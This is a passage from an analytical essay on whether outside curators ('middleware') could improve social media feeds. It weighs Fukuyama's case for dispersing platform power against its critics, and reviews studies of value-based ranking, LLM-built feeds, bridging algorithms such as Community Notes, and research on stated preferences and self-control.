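Some people may want a different feed without wanting a calmer one. Keller imagines a version of YouTube curated by a group affiliated with Black Lives Matter, and a family-friendly Facebook from Disney. Fukuyama's examples include universities rating websites for academic credibility and an Amazon search that favours eco-friendly products. He also argues that Facebook will never know enough about the politics of 180 countries to judge what a disputed flag means in each, but that people in Kurdistan or Turkey could run a service with the local knowledge to do so. *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (Reisman, 2021) reports that Robert Faris and Joan Donovan of Harvard, who are otherwise critical of middleware, liked the idea of choosing one's own curator and suggested hiring thousands of librarians to do the work.

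This is the most modest form of the prediction and perhaps the most plausible, because a platform's program ranks everyone's posts for one goal even though people have different goals. But specialists could serve a need without improving anyone's wellbeing, for example by offering a feed for people who love political fights.

Fukuyama himself asked why these services don't already exist if people want them so much. He blamed a lack of revenue, and wasn't sure that even NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources for credibility, would survive in the long run. Keller adds that curation is expensive. Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and small curators can't each pay a translator whenever a Brazilian pop song goes viral. They could share a database of such facts, but nobody had built one, and its entries might repeat the big platforms' judgements.

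### Power over what everyone sees

Fukuyama's own case for middleware, in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), rests on the platforms' political power. In a passage reproduced in Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*, he, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel compared that power to a loaded weapon on a table. They thought the people now at the table probably wouldn't fire it, but that someone worse could come along.

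Fukuyama points to public broadcasters as a precedent. In several European countries they became the trusted source of news, and mainstream politicians welcomed them. Populist governments in Hungary and Poland then took over their countries' broadcasters and gained a powerful tool that others had built. In 2021, the year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Fukuyama asked people who wanted the platform to guard democracy how they would feel if a tycoon like Rupert Murdoch owned it.

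Spreading users across many curators limits the power of each one, whatever it ranks for. A candidate whose posts are buried by a curator serving 80 percent of users can lose up to 80 percent of her audience, but if the largest curator serves 10 percent, she can lose only a tenth, and users who notice can switch. Fukuyama doubts that breaking up the companies would spread users out, because people want to be where their friends are, and one of the "baby Facebooks" would soon grow to its parent's size.

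His critics in the *Journal of Democracy* thought he had picked the wrong problem. Faris and Donovan accused him of dismissing the threat from people who use open forums to manipulate debate and harass minorities. In a later session of the same event, which Hendrix also transcribed, Faris asked whether anyone would have been happier in autumn 2020 with curators that freely spread the claim of a stolen election. He expected Fox News, Breitbart and Infowars to compete for conservatives' feeds and harden existing divisions. Donovan noted that when platforms ban a well-known agitator and he moves to a smaller service, his audience halves almost immediately. A curator friendly to him might prevent that loss.

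Fukuyama agreed in his reply that this threat is the central one facing American democracy. He ruled out suppressing lawful speech but wanted to stop platforms from amplifying it artificially. That distinction is harder to draw than he suggests, because the pro-Trump curator he thought inevitable would also amplify everything Trump said. Its subscribers would have asked for this, but whether their choice makes it acceptable depends on how much of the harm falls on people who didn't subscribe. Donovan gives him some support on platform size. She thinks the hope of better moderation doesn't justify letting platforms grow so large, and that manipulation would cost more if it had to reach users across many competitors.

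Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that monitors technology companies, blamed the advertising business and preferred strong privacy law to middleware. According to Reisman's summary, she objected that curators funded by a share of advertising revenue would still chase engagement, and that those funded by grants would follow their funders' priorities. Fukuyama replied that privacy rules wouldn't reduce a platform's power to amplify or suppress messages, and might protect companies that already hold huge stores of data. He had no answer to the funding objection, and told the panel "we really don't know". Maréchal's point about advertising weakens the prediction of better feeds more than the case for dispersing power, because power would still be spread among several curators even if they all chased engagement. Her point about grants could also weaken the case for dispersal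 if most curators depended on one government.

Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan thought that middleware alone couldn't address the platforms' harms and wanted rules on privacy, transparency and competition. According to Reisman, they also suggested regulating the dominant platforms, which they considered natural monopolies, as utilities. Fukuyama objected that their wish to remove hate speech even from small platforms was incompatible with the First Amendment. He also thought Americans were too divided to let the state decide what counts as balanced coverage. He acknowledged that Germany and Denmark, where people trust government more, can regulate the internet, so this part of his case depends partly on conditions in the United States.

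Keller, whose comments Fukuyama mostly took as friendly amendments, described the underlying dilemma. Very large platforms are easier to control, which helps when the goal is to remove images of child abuse, but governments can also pressure them. She gave the example of China getting Apple to remove the *New York Times* app from its Chinese store. She sided with Fukuyama because she doesn't trust any institution to stay benign.

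By July 2021, Fukuyama had concluded that only the light version of middleware was politically feasible. In that version, middleware labels posts but the platform still ranks them, so the platform can push a candidate far down the feed, and labels don't help users with posts they never see. Dispersing power over the feed therefore requires a heavier version. Fukuyama also conceded that middleware can't restore posts a platform has taken down, and he said Facebook had taken down criticism of India's prime minister.

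### Valuing the choice itself

The economist Robert Sugden offers another reason to value choice, one that concerns the individual user more than the public. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he criticises economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes.

Sugden starts from the fact that people's choices depend on how someone arranges the options. A cafeteria customer takes the cake if it comes first on the counter and the fruit if that comes first. Many behavioural economists would ask which one she truly prefers and treat the other choice as an error. Sugden thinks they are assuming that she has a perfectly rational self with settled preferences, and that her psychology gets in its way. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning power, she might still feel more drawn to whichever she saw first, without making any mistake in her reasoning.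 In that case, she may have no true preference for economists to find.

Sugden judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people. He thinks it is good for a person to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, as long as she pays for it and others agree to supply it. He treats all her choices as her own, including those she didn't plan and those she later regrets. On this view, nobody has to decide whether the woman is her real self when she subscribes to a quiet feed on Sunday or when she watches clips on Monday. Kleinberg and colleagues make that judgement when they side with the far-sighted self.

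Sugden's standard supports an open market, but for a reason that people hoping for healthier feeds may not like. Under this standard, another addictive curator adds to a user's opportunities just as another restful one does. The standard is also hard to apply to curators that lock users in. A curator that won't let a user leave before Friday gives her an extra option on Sunday but leaves her with fewer on Monday if she signs up, and the standard doesn't obviously settle which matters more.

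A natural reply is that some choices deserve less respect because somebody engineered them. Ghosh and Srinivasan write that platforms use detailed profiles to "algorithmically manipulate the individual's media experience". Some ordering is unavoidable; a cafeteria, for example, has to put either the cake or the fruit first. But if a program has tried thousands of arrangements of a feed on a user and kept the ones she couldn't resist, her choice mostly shows how well the program works.

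Sugden can accept part of this reply. A curator that lies about what it does or hides how to leave reduces a user's opportunities, and one can object to that without knowing her true preference. It is harder to object to a curator that is honest, easy to leave and extremely good at finding posts she can't stop reading. A critic would need some account of what is good for her, and Sugden doubts that anyone has such an account. The reply is also stronger against clicks than against subscriptions, because a person choosing from a plain list of curators, with no posts on the screen, faces much less of this pressure, provided that nobody has rigged the list.

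### Evidence that would tell against each argument

The prediction that users would make better choices can be tested in two parts, timing and unbundling. To test timing, a researcher could ask half of a group to choose tomorrow's curator today and the other half to choose as they open the app. If both halves chose alike, choosing in a calm moment would have made no difference. A test of unbundling would have to let people change curators without losing any friends, and give outside curators adequate money and the same data as the platform. Otherwise, low use of the alternatives would prove little. If, under those conditions, most people actively chose an engagement-maximising curator and still used it months later, bundling would not explain why they stayed.

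The prediction would fail whether those people were content with their choice or regretted it, but for different reasons. If they were content, Thompson would be right that platforms were already giving people what they wanted, whereas regret would mean the pessimists were right that people choose badly even when they have several curators to choose from.

Neither result would weaken Fukuyama's argument much. If users were spread across twenty independent curators, no single owner could hide a candidate from everyone, even if every curator maximised engagement. His argument would be weaker if nearly everyone stayed with the platform's default even after its owner had plainly abused it, or if all twenty curators relied on one supplier for their rankings. The harm that Faris fears could also outweigh the benefit of dispersing power, but showing that would require evidence of how separate feeds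 affect politics, not of which feeds people prefer.

Good choices could even keep power from being dispersed. Suppose 90 percent of users moved to one outside curator because it served them extremely well, and were still glad of it a year later. Those who predicted better choices would be right, but a new company would hold the kind of concentrated power that worries Fukuyama.

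## How curators could rank by reflective preferences or by bridging

Pessimists and optimists about an open market both tend to take the available curators as given. A third group, mostly computer scientists who build feeds, thinks the outcome depends on which curators people build. They think users may stay with engagement ranking because the alternatives they have seen are a plain chronological list or a page of fiddly settings, and that a better curator could persuade them to switch.

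Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that an outside curator with no other information would have to rely on clicks and time spent, so people building curators are looking for other information. Some ask the user what she wants, more carefully than a settings page does. This helps only if her answers are more considered than her clicks and she is willing to do the work of answering. Others use bridging, which doesn't require her to say what she wants, but a curator that uses it still has to give her a reason to choose it.

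### Turning a wish into a ranking

A curator can put a stated wish straight into the scoring formula. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, replace the chance of a like or a reply with nineteen values, such as caring, tradition, pleasure and power, which they take from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model reads each post and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program computes

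score = sum of (weight × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, pleasure to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the rest at 0. With made-up ratings, the holiday photograph and the political clip from earlier would score as follows.

| Post | Caring | Pleasure | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 + 2 − 0 = 5 |
| Political clip | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 + 2 − 5 = −3 |

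Someone who set power to 1 and caring to 0 would see the clip first, by a score of 7 to 2. The ratings measure only support for a value, so a post that mocks caring gets a 0 for caring, as does an unrelated post such as a weather forecast.

In their first study, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 141 American users of X a questionnaire about their values. They then showed each person two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. People picked correctly in 76.1 percent of trials, against 50 percent for guessing. In the second study, 250 people set the value weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. They later recognised their own feed 72.6 percent of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5 percent if they had moved several.

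So the ranking roughly follows people's instructions, though the result is harder to recognise when they ask for several things at once. The study doesn't show whether people like the result, because they only had to recognise the value-ranked feed, not choose it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study would be needed to find out whether and when people would choose such a feed over an engagement-based one. They also report almost no correlation between the order people created and X's (0.06, where 1 would mean the same order), and conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. I don't think that follows, since a random shuffle would also have scored about 0.

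A deeper problem is that sliders record what a person cares about, which may not be what she wants to read. A nurse can value caring above everything and still want to read jokes after a twelve-hour shift. Lessin's worry about self-image also applies, because few people like to tell a computer that they want more power and less humility.

Plain language lets users say more. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a tool of that name that builds a Bluesky feed from a written request. It works in four steps:

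- **Planning.** A language model turns the request into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, both of which the user can edit.
- **Sourcing.** The program collects recent posts from those accounts, hashtags, searches and other people's feeds.
- **Curating.** A model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the lists and drops the zeros.
- **Ranking.** The program combines that score with how recent and how popular the post is, in proportions the user picks.

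Popularity here means likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies, so engagement can still affect the ranking, but the user decides how much it counts. Seven annotators compared a sample of posts with the requests they were meant to match. They judged 70 percent relevant and thought 7 percent should have been excluded.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of their enthusiasm was specific to Bonsai. Some said that on ordinary feeds they had been careful about what they liked or replied to, because every reaction would change what they saw next. With Bonsai, they said, they could argue with a post without being shown more like it. Sliders and surveys wouldn't have revealed this benefit.

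Others disliked having to spell things out. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. An engagement-based program would have inferred the same wish from the posts they skipped, sparing them the discomfort. It's hard to say whether the wish or the discomfort is the better guide. The discomfort may have been squeamishness about a reasonable limit, or the kind of second thought that a reflective preference is supposed to include.

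### Wishes that people haven't worked out yet

People often have only a vague idea of what they want, which limits how useful their written requests can be. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap and think it is a major reason custom feeds aren't more widespread. People ask for "funny posts" or "important news" without foreseeing the choices those words leave open.

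Their remedy is an interview with a language model, loosely like a librarian's reference interview. The user first explains what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then what makes a post good or bad, including its tone. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. One participant asked to learn about events in "my community", specified northeast Ohio in reply to a follow-up question, and ended up with fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

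The study's 400 participants first wrote a description of a feed with little guidance. Half then had the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with instructions that covered the same topics as the interview. Each person compared the top twenty posts from their two feeds without knowing which was which.

| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
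|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The written-instructions group matters because a second attempt might produce a better feed even without the interview questions. It didn't, so the questions seem to have helped, though the gap between the groups was modest. People approved of 56 percent of the posts in their interview feeds and 50 percent of those in their first feeds.

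The interview also made people fussier, and they rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs. This is the best sign in any of these studies that a design got people to think rather than just recording another passing answer. But it also suggests that the interview partly created the preferences it was measuring, which fits Sugden's view, since he doubts that people have settled preferences to discover.

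More thought didn't always produce a better feed. Some participants found their interview feed repetitive, and one who had asked for Star Wars got unrelated posts. Popowski and colleagues explain that each extra condition rules out more of the available posts, until those left meet the minor conditions but not the main one. They used a fixed set of 20,000 posts, and a larger set would probably help.

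The study compared two custom feeds. It did not compare the interview feed with X's For You, and nobody used the interview feed for a week. It is a fair test of how to ask people about their preferences, but it provides little evidence about whether they would leave an engagement-maximising curator for the interview feed.

### Work that users put off

Engagement ranking asks nothing of the user beyond scrolling, and any design that relies on her answers has to compete with that.

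Of Bonsai's fifteen users, four put real work into their feeds and thought it was worth it, including one who said a college sports feed would become their default. Five made a few edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six found their first feed disappointing, and either gave up on it or built a different one that suited them better. El Malki and colleagues noticed that the people who persisted tended to have used feed-building tools before or to strongly want one specific thing. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy", which may be true of most people.

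If users won't go to the settings page, a curator can ask about their preferences while they watch. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts. A user might write "see more scientific fun facts" and "avoid video games". The extension compares each upcoming video with her list and shows a small question on the screen when it can't tell whether the video fits. If she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it offers to add an "avoid" entry.

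Compass then acts on the list without waiting for her. It hides videos that match an "avoid" entry. If fewer than 6 percent of the past two days' videos match a "see more" entry, it plays and likes matching videos in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more of them. When that is too slow, it inserts a video itself. Compass is in effect a small piece of middleware that works without YouTube's cooperation, by feeding it fake engagement.

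The study again had fifteen people, recruited through personal contacts. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version with the same kind of list on a separate page and a button to update the feed, but no questions in the feed. Everyone had up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Average per person | Compass | Separate page only |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to the list | 11.50 | 0.14 |
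| Share of videos matching a "see more" entry | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the separate page made only one refinement in total, even though they were being paid, and one of them forgot that the extension existed. This is a bad sign for any curator that relies on users to keep their settings up to date.

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Compass itself was pushing matching videos into the feed. The third is more informative, because those videos took up a larger share of Compass users' time than of their feed, so users weren't just swiping past what they had said they wanted. Their behaviour matched their stated preferences, whereas Facebook found that people asked for news but clicked on baby photos.

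Although Compass's questions were small, people swiped past 72.3 percent of its prompts without responding, and gave feedback the program could use on 16.4 percent. Barua and colleagues regard the swiping as acceptable, because a prompt that people can ignore doesn't spoil the browsing. I mostly agree, although it means a few answers steer the whole feed.

Compass is meant to reach reflective preferences, not just stated ones, but it's doubtful how far it did. People mostly wrote entries about topics, such as football or recipes, and rarely about habits, such as compulsive use. Someone who regrets watching clips for forty minutes a night could therefore get better clips but still watch for just as long. Compass users rated their time as better spent than the comparison group did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with fifteen people only a very large difference would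 have been. The paper cites regret as a reason for building such tools, but neither it nor the other three studies measured regret.

All four studies paid their participants, from about $4 for a single session to $80 for the ten days with Compass. This makes the participants' reports of low effort hard to interpret. Interviewees in the elicitation study reported about the same mental effort as the people who wrote their own descriptions, and slightly less frustration, but they were there to do a task, unlike someone who has just opened an app on the bus.

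Much of the remaining burden falls on whoever runs the curator. Bonsai has a large language model read every candidate post, which El Malki and colleagues acknowledge is too slow and expensive for a big platform. They suggest using large models to help users set their goals and cheaper ones to do the daily ranking. They also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company justifies leaving its main feed unchanged by pointing to controls that hardly anyone uses.

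### Posts that both sides value

Bridging starts from other people's reactions. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use the word for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. The goal is not to make everyone agree. For a feed, the simplest version counts approval from both sides of a divide, whereas engagement ranking considers only whether people similar to the user liked a post. Approval from both sides is only a rough sign of understanding, because a puppy video can get plenty of it without building any trust between them.

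The best-known working system is Community Notes on X, formerly called Birdwatch, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The program has to decide which notes to show everyone. Counting votes would favour whichever side had more raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, instead try to predict every individual rating:

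predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term. It is high for someone who calls nearly everything helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, or how helpful people find this note beyond what the other terms explain.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs it lowers it.

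The program adjusts all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that it learns viewpoints from whatever best accounts for differences in how people rate notes, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint factors can account for the ratings and the note term stays small. The note term rises when both sides like the note, because the viewpoint factors can't account for that agreement. This term is the note's score, and X shows the note only if the score reaches a cut-off, which *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives as 0.4, and the note meets some other conditions.

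A curator could score posts in the same way. Suppose raters come from two sides, with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, and 80 percent of them are on the + side. Ratings run from 0 to 1, the overall mean is 0.2, and every rater term is zero. The curator scores two posts, the political clip, which the + side loves, and a reporter's account of a flood barrier's failure, which both sides moderately like.

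| Post | Average on the + side | Average on the − side | Plain average | Post term | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political clip | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Flood report | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The clip's post term *i* and viewpoint factor *f* must satisfy 0.2 + *i* + *f* = 0.95 on one side and 0.2 + *i* − *f* = 0.05 on the other, so *i* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.45. The clip has the higher plain average because its fans are in the majority. But its post term is only 0.30, while the flood report's is 0.45, so only the flood report is above 0.4.

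This leaves out a penalty that X's version applies to large note terms, so that a note can't be published on the strength of two or three very positive early ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty acts as if every note began with about nine ratings that pull its note term towards zero. With it, the flood report would need roughly 70 real ratings to get past 0.4. The same paper found that, of about 530,000 notes that had met every other condition in the main model, a third would qualify if they received more ratings of the same quality. Too few ratings would probably be a bigger problem for a feed than for notes, because most posts in a feed are stale within a day and never get 70 considered ratings.

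X's model also allows for only one line of disagreement, but *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds two in the ratings. A post could therefore please people on both sides of the main divide and still be hated by people on one side of the second.

People who read a Community Note don't have to rate it, because volunteers already have. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed 34.6 million ratings from about 406,000 raters, or some 85 each, after leaving out the least active. A feed would need far more ratings than that, so a bridging curator would be tempted to use ordinary likes instead. Likes take no extra effort, but they are the same passing reactions that engagement ranking uses, and gathering them from both sides doesn't make them more thoughtful. Community Notes ratings are a little better than likes because the form asks whether a note is helpful and lets raters give reasons,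 but that isn't the same as asking whether they were glad to have seen it.

The method works reasonably well for its original job of choosing notes to attach to posts on X. Wojcik and colleagues found that people with different politics rated the chosen notes as helpful more consistently than notes chosen by requiring 84 percent of raters to approve. People who saw the notes were also less likely to share the posts they were attached to. But X shows the notes to everyone, whereas users would have to choose a bridging feed.

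### Who gains from a bridging feed

Wojcik and colleagues point out that this kind of model is normally used to personalise recommendations. A streaming service, for example, would rank by the whole predicted rating. For a user on the + side, the predicted ratings are 0.95 for the clip and 0.70 for the flood report, so she would get the clip first. Bridging leaves out the product of the viewpoint factors, the only part of the prediction that depends on how her taste differs from other people's. If the ratings reflect what she enjoys, she will enjoy a bridging feed less than a personalised one.

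How much she loses depends on her politics. The full prediction is 0.50 + 0.45*f*ᵤ for the clip and 0.65 + 0.05*f*ᵤ for the flood report, so anyone whose viewpoint factor is below 0.375 would prefer the flood report. People in the middle therefore lose nothing by choosing a bridging curator, while strong partisans lose the most, so in an open market bridging feeds would tend to attract the people who need them least.

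When a partisan switches to a bridging curator, society becomes slightly calmer for everyone, including her. Suppose a network has a million users, and each partisan who switches gives up 1 unit of enjoyment a day. She also passes on fewer humiliating clips and is less hostile to other people, which is worth 10 units in total, spread evenly over all the users, so her own share is 0.00001 units. If every user were a partisan and all of them switched, each would give up 1 unit and receive 10. But whatever the others do, each is better off by almost a full unit if she doesn't switch.

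Economists call this a public good, and it creates a problem that the other designs don't have. An interview or a Sunday-evening choice can help a user who acts against her own interests on impulse, but here she can reflect for a week and still correctly conclude that she would lose more than she gained by switching. In a footnote, Ovadya and Thorburn say an economist might describe the goal as countering an externality, a harm that falls on other people, by "intentionally subsidizing bridging".

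A subsidy could take several forms. A foundation could pay to make a bridging curator better than its rivals in other ways, such as faster loading or good local news. A platform could make bridging the default. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest building it into feeds that users otherwise control, as a check on filter bubbles, and limiting how far anyone can mute a value. These might all work, but defaults and limits work largely because people don't have to choose them, so their popularity would be weak evidence of what people want.

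The problem may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, people contribute to public goods. They vote, for example, although one vote almost never decides anything, and some would probably choose a bridging feed for similar reasons. Second, partisans may lose less than a unit by choosing bridging, or even gain from it, if they find the clips tiring. Participants in the Bonsai study asked for feeds without outrage or "quote-dunking" for their own sake. But most of what they wanted was less politics, and a filter that removes politics altogether would give them that more easily than bridging. The users with a private reason to choose bridging over a filter are those who want to follow politics and hear what the other side finds reasonable.

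Ovadya and Thorburn say that ranking more for bridging means, by definition, ranking less for engagement, but they leave open how much the two conflict. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest to test alternative rankings on real feeds, was designed partly to measure this. If the conflict is mild, a curator could mix in a fair amount of bridging before its partisan users noticed. In the example, the flood report stays on top for a user on the + side as long as the curator includes less than 37.5 percent of the viewpoint product in its score.

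## Whether people endorse what engages them

Welfare-serving curators can improve on engagement-maximising ones only if the posts that engage people differ from the posts they would want on reflection. If the two mostly match, carefully interviewing users will produce much the same feed as counting their likes. Researchers have measured the difference by asking people about the posts a platform picked for them, and by seeing how many people limit their own use when given the chance.

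### What users said about their own timelines

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking without the company's help. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program would have shown each person. The researchers separately fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

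People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry commentators will find angry tweets in both the newest-first list and the ranked one. Comparing the two lists shows what the ranking program adds to the user's own choices.

Participants rated the average author's anger at 0.55 in the ranked list and 0.35 in the newest-first one, on a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 62 percent of political tweets in the ranked list expressed some anger and 44 percent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52 and 37 percent in the newest-first list. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety after the ranked tweets.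 Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for whether people come back.

For every tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

| Answer | All tweets, ranked | All tweets, newest first | Political tweets, ranked | Political tweets, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 63% | 56% | 60% |
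| Indifferent | 22% | 24% | 22% | 24% |
| No | 13% | 13% | 22% | 16% |

People wanted most of the tweets in either list. The ranking program was slightly better overall than the newest-first list at showing people tweets they wanted, but worse for political tweets, so it must have been better for the rest. If about a quarter of the tweets were political, as the study's other averages suggest, people wanted roughly 68 percent of the non-political tweets that the program picked, against 63 percent of those in the newest-first list. Thompson's view that behaviour reveals what people want is therefore fairly accurate for jokes, sport and hobbies.

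Overall, though, users rated the ranked feed only a little higher than a newest-first list. That improvement is small given that Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the service.

### What ranking by their answers would change

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent or −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. People said yes to nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so most had said yes to more than ten. For them, the new list was a random selection of the tweets they wanted.

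Compared with Twitter's ranking, this list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and readers felt happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so a Democrat would still have seen about as many Democrats insulting Republicans.

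Ranking by stated preferences could strengthen echo chambers. Twitter's own ranking, if anything, weakened them for left-leaning users, since 16 percent of the political tweets it showed them leaned right, compared with 8 percent in their newest-first feeds. For right-leaning users, 21 percent of the political tweets leaned left in both feeds.

Milli and colleagues discuss earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from people of their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. Agan and colleagues attributed this to biases in quick reactions that people drop when they stop to think. Favouring one's own political side seems different. People still did it when asked to think about each tweet, so it may be a preference they endorse.

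The third list drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had picked. Participants might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets by putting the less hostile one first, instead of ordering them at random. This cut hostility sharply without showing people more from their own side. Because there were so many ties, a curator could do a good deal for the rest of society before it had to show anyone a post they wanted less.

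### Feeds built for someone else

Young adults who built a whole feed seemed more high-minded than people who rated tweets one at a time. In Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia's *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such posts in their ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but they did not engage more with the reliable posts.

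That result can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded the four who didn't. The threshold for having a gap was also probably low. Participants met it if they had engaged with a kind of low-quality post but then gave it one coin or none, and anyone who spread their ten coins as evenly as possible over the eight posts would give most of them one.

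Kim and colleagues interviewed twenty people aged 19 to 24. Each participant picked one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a set of fifteen into an ideal feed for that person. The researchers then compared these feeds with the same posts sorted by how much engagement they had drawn on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random feeds did. Participants put reliable sources at the top, and most said they preferred their own version to the engagement feed, which one called a "war zone".

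These feeds also balanced left and right about as evenly as the engagement feed, which had started with a deliberately balanced set of posts. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences needn't create echo chambers.

Milli and colleagues' results point the other way, probably because of whom people were choosing for. Kim and colleagues used invented users so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. But people often recommend for others what they wouldn't pick for themselves. One participant left out darker topics because the invented user didn't "need to deal with something like this". Only five of the twenty mentioned entertainment as something a feed should offer, and it is hard to believe that so few want it in their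 own feeds. The exercise is better evidence of what these young adults think a feed should contain than of which feed they would open.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two had deliberately thought like a social media company trying to hold people's attention. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which American news sources were reliable, so they favoured attention-grabbing posts. Reflection didn't help these two because they lacked the knowledge to act on it, and they might have done better by letting a curator they trusted choose the posts.

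### Time that people try to limit

A test of what people do about their own habits gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on their opinions about posts. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports such a test, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. At the start, an app on their Android phones recorded an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the others said they used them too much.

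One randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, which suggests that much of that time was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. In the three weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using social media less had made it easier to keep using it less, so habit accounts for part of the time people spend on it.

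Another randomly chosen group got a commitment device that let them set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. When they reached the limit, the app closed. Some could extend a limit after waiting up to twenty minutes, while others could not extend it at all. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89 percent set a limit tight enough to restrict their use, and 78 percent still had one in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

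This is far more demand for self-restraint than Laibson's short list of products suggests. But the surveys added to it by asking participants how much time they would ideally spend on each app and encouraging them to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues think that simply offering the tool would have had less effect. In their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note that most big platforms and phones now have such limits, buried in settings menus, and that few people use them.

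Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. In their sense, a person has a self-control problem if she uses an app more today than she would have chosen for herself in advance. The 22 minutes that people cut with the limits are a direct estimate of this. But each extra session strengthens the habit, which leads to more sessions later. With this effect included, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. More than half of the 48 minutes therefore depends on how habits build up and fade in the model.

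People vary widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The study also suggests that the woman who expects to leave a feed after ten minutes and stays for sixty is not typical, at least when people predict their use over weeks rather than single visits. Participants without the payments or the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. They knew roughly how much time they would spend, and many wanted to spend less. People who know this about themselves have a reason to look for a different curator, so the finding supports the optimists more than it would if people saw no problem with their use.

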